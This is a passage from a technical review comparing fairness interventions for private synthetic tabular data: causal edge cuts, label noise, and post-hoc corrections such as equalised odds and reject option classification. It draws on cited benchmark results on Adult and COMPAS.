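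A second reason may be that when MST can't measure one pair, it uses that part of its budget to measure another. In the PrivCI example, ruling out a link between sex and marital status freed budget to measure sex with education. A surrogate value, by contrast, replaces an input with noise and adds no information.

The ratio is only a rough guide, because removing later edges can lower AUROC more than removing earlier ones. In the marginals-based synthesizers, moving from the conditional to the parity cut on Adult lowers AUROC by a further 0.097 but reduces the gap by only 0.022. The GANs and diffusion models had already removed more of their gap with the conditional cut, which may explain some of their larger AUROC loss per edge.

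### How much of the benefit is lost accuracy

Making a classifier worse tends to shrink its parity gap. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) account for this with a baseline called Fairea, which replaces a random share of a classifier's predictions with the most common outcome.

Suppose a classifier on the Adult dataset is 85% accurate and has a fairness gap of 18 points. About 75% of people in the dataset have a low income, so changing a random half of the predictions to "low income" lowers accuracy to about 80% and halves the gap to 9 points. A correction that also lowers accuracy to 80% is worth using only if it leaves a gap of less than 9 points.

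Golob and colleagues made a similar comparison in a larger study of 11 datasets, using d-separation to choose the conditional cut. They scrambled the outcome labels in the synthetic table until a classifier lost as much AUROC as it would have with the cut. The next table shows how much this noise reduced the gap, as a share of the reduction from each cut.

| | Conditional cut | Parity cut |
|---|---|---|
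| Diffusion | 75% | 96% |
| TabPFN | 82% | 98% |

By this measure, only 2% to 4% of the parity cut's benefit and 18% to 25% of the conditional cut's benefit depend on which links the builder removed. Any other change that lowered accuracy equally would have achieved the rest.

This is a serious objection to cutting edges, but the measure favours noise. Suppose a publisher replaces a share q of the labels with random draws from the overall distribution. The probability of each outcome becomes

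P′(y | x) = (1 − q) · P(y | x) + q · P(y)

This moves every score towards the average without changing their order. On Adult, someone with a score of 0.80 falls below 0.5 once q exceeds about 0.55. With enough noise, a classifier with a 0.5 threshold predicts a low income for almost everyone, so the gap disappears. But its scores can still favour men, and a user who lowers the threshold to select the top quarter could bring the gap back.

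The noise also becomes less effective as the table grows, because a classifier with enough rows can recover the original order of the scores. In the chain S → B → Y, scrambling half the labels changes the scores from 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.35. A well-trained classifier with a threshold of 0.5 still makes the same decisions, so its 40-point gap remains. Cutting B → Y removes the gap at every threshold, and more rows bring the classifier closer to that result.

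The structure therefore seems to improve reliability more than the average trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A more balanced comparison would repeat the noise experiment with several thresholds and table sizes. But reliability matters little when the classifier is no better than chance. If a parity cut gives an AUROC of 0.49, the publisher could omit the outcome column from the table without making prediction any worse for users.

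### Post-hoc correction on private tables

Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested eight standard corrections on classifiers trained on private synthetic tables. Three change the table before training, two constrain the training, and three adjust the finished classifier's predictions. The main experiments used the synthesizer AIM, four datasets, three kinds of classifier, twelve privacy budgets and 20 seeds.

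On average, the corrections reduced the parity gap by 8.8 percentage points and the gap in true positive rates by 11.9 points, but increased the accuracy gap between groups by 2.0 points. The parity gap shrank in 74% of about 21,000 paired comparisons and stayed the same or grew in the rest.

Adjusting the predictions worked best. The two strongest methods were the equalised-odds correction by Hardt and colleagues and reject option classification, which changes decisions near the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group. Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined predictive performance and fairness into a single score, on which the better of these two methods beat the best table correction in 73% of comparisons and the best training constraint in 79%. They suggest that adjusting predictions is less sensitive to the noise in a private table than learning a correction from the table.

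Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reached a similar conclusion for classifiers trained on real data. They trained 11,000 models and took the most accurate one for each task. Using that model with a separate threshold for each group matched or beat the accuracy of every other method they tested, at every level of difference in error rates between groups.

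They argue that earlier studies compared methods built on models of unequal quality. To correct for this, they choose new group thresholds for each constrained model to maximise its accuracy, which shows how good its scores are without the constraint. They call this unprocessing.

Unprocessing also suggests that adjusting thresholds is easier to reverse than cutting an edge. An organisation that adjusts thresholds keeps the original scores and can change its policy later. A cut removes the information from the table, so nobody can recover the original scores from it. This protects against careless users, but a publisher who cuts the wrong edge has to generate the table again.

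Golob and colleagues added their cuts to the Angelozzi and Arcolezi benchmark, using MST instead of AIM. These are some of the parity gaps at ε = 10. Reweighing weights each combination of group and outcome differently in training.

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Reweighing | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| Reject option | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Equalised-odds correction | 0.015 | 0.023 |
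| Conditional cut | 0.029 | 0.155 |
| Parity cut | 0.006 | 0.148 |

The parity cut has the smallest gap on Adult, but its lead over the equalised-odds correction is negligible. At ε = 1 the correction has the smaller gap, at 0.009 compared with 0.010 for the parity cut. On COMPAS, the equalised-odds correction is clearly better.

These figures are weak evidence of which method is more useful, because nearly every classifier was within a percentage point of the accuracy it would have had by always predicting the most common outcome. For example, the equalised-odds correction left a parity gap of 0.015 on Adult, where Chen and colleagues report that 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income. If the correction made the error rates exactly equal for men and women, the formula for the parity gap under equalised odds implies that the classifier predicted a high income for high earners only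 about 7.5 percentage points more often than for low earners.

The choice of synthesizer probably contributes to this. Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that classifiers trained on MST's tables performed well below those trained on real data, even with large privacy budgets, and no correction eliminated the difference. In Golob and colleagues' main experiments, PrivBayes reached an AUROC of 0.839 on Adult without a cut, compared with 0.742 for MST. Repeating the comparison with PrivBayes or AIM would be more informative.

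Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned the corrections that adjust predictions on real records, an advantage that outside users may lack. The privacy guarantee did not cover these records, which made up a fifth of the data. When they used private synthetic records instead, the same two methods still gave the best trade-offs, though the noise affected them more when ε was below 1.

### Whether a cut stays with the table

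Golob and colleagues argue that a cut is the only intervention that comes with the released table and that users can't drop. The argument holds against corrections to a classifier or its predictions, which depend on whoever trains the classifier. But a publisher can also repair a table before releasing it, and users can't drop that repair either.

Bullwinkel and colleagues randomly discarded real records before training their synthesizers, until every combination of group and outcome was equally common. This was associated with fairer classifiers and almost no loss of accuracy. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* equalises the outcome probabilities across groups, either while the generator draws records or afterwards, and reports fair predictions on the original data at every threshold.

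Unlike most table repairs, the cut comes with a proof of fairness for real people, provided that the builder's graph is right. A small gap in the table doesn't guarantee this. *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* (Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues, 2022) studied a GAN with a fairness penalty. The GAN's tables had small gaps, but classifiers trained on them could still be unfair on real data. This happened at most penalty strengths, except where the penalty was too weak to make the table fair or so strong that the generator produced only the most common outcome.

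Even a correct cut doesn't bind every user. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes users who want to discriminate, users who care only about accuracy and users who want to be fair. Proposition 1 covers a user who wants accuracy and has no other data. An employer can still reject every woman, and a lender with its own repayment records can train on those instead.

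Lechner and colleagues prove that no fixed way of encoding people's features can guarantee demographic parity in every population, unless it allows only classifiers that treat everyone the same. If a classifier accepts some people and rejects others, then in some possible population it accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Proposition 1 avoids this result by assuming that certain independences hold in the population concerned.

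It can also be a disadvantage that the cut stays with the table. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) uses synthetic tables to check AI systems for bias. If a publisher has cut the edges into the outcome, an auditor can still compare how often a system accepts men and women, because the other columns keep their relation to sex. But the auditor can't measure the system's error rates, because the outcomes no longer depend on those columns as they do in reality. An economist studying the pay gap would have a similar problem. Publishers should therefore state which edges they cut. Also releasing an uncut table would help these users, but it would let everyone else train on the original disparity.

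### When to use each

An organisation that trains its own classifier and makes its own decisions should usually correct the predictions. It can check the result against real outcomes and adjust the thresholds when its applicants change. If the law prevents it from using S for each decision, it can use a method that needs S only in training, such as reweighing. Another option is *FairPFN*, a tabular model trained in advance to remove the causal effect of S from its predictions without being given a causal graph.

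Cutting edges from the graph makes more sense than correcting later when a publisher releases a table to strangers, knows which outcome they will predict, and has good reason to trust the graph. If the publisher can defend the choice of admissible variables, the conditional cut is usually better, since the parity cut often leaves little to predict with. If the table also needs a privacy guarantee, a marginals-based synthesizer loses the least accuracy, but the publisher should check the remaining gap on real people. For a table meant mainly for research or auditing, leaving the edges in place and letting users correct their own classifiers is better.

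Users can also correct a classifier trained on a table that already has a cut. In *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025) tested four table corrections on synthetic versions of three education datasets, including tables generated by DECAF. The corrections improved fairness more on synthetic data than on real data. DECAF had the best balance of privacy and fairness among the five generators they compared, but its tables gave less accurate predictions.
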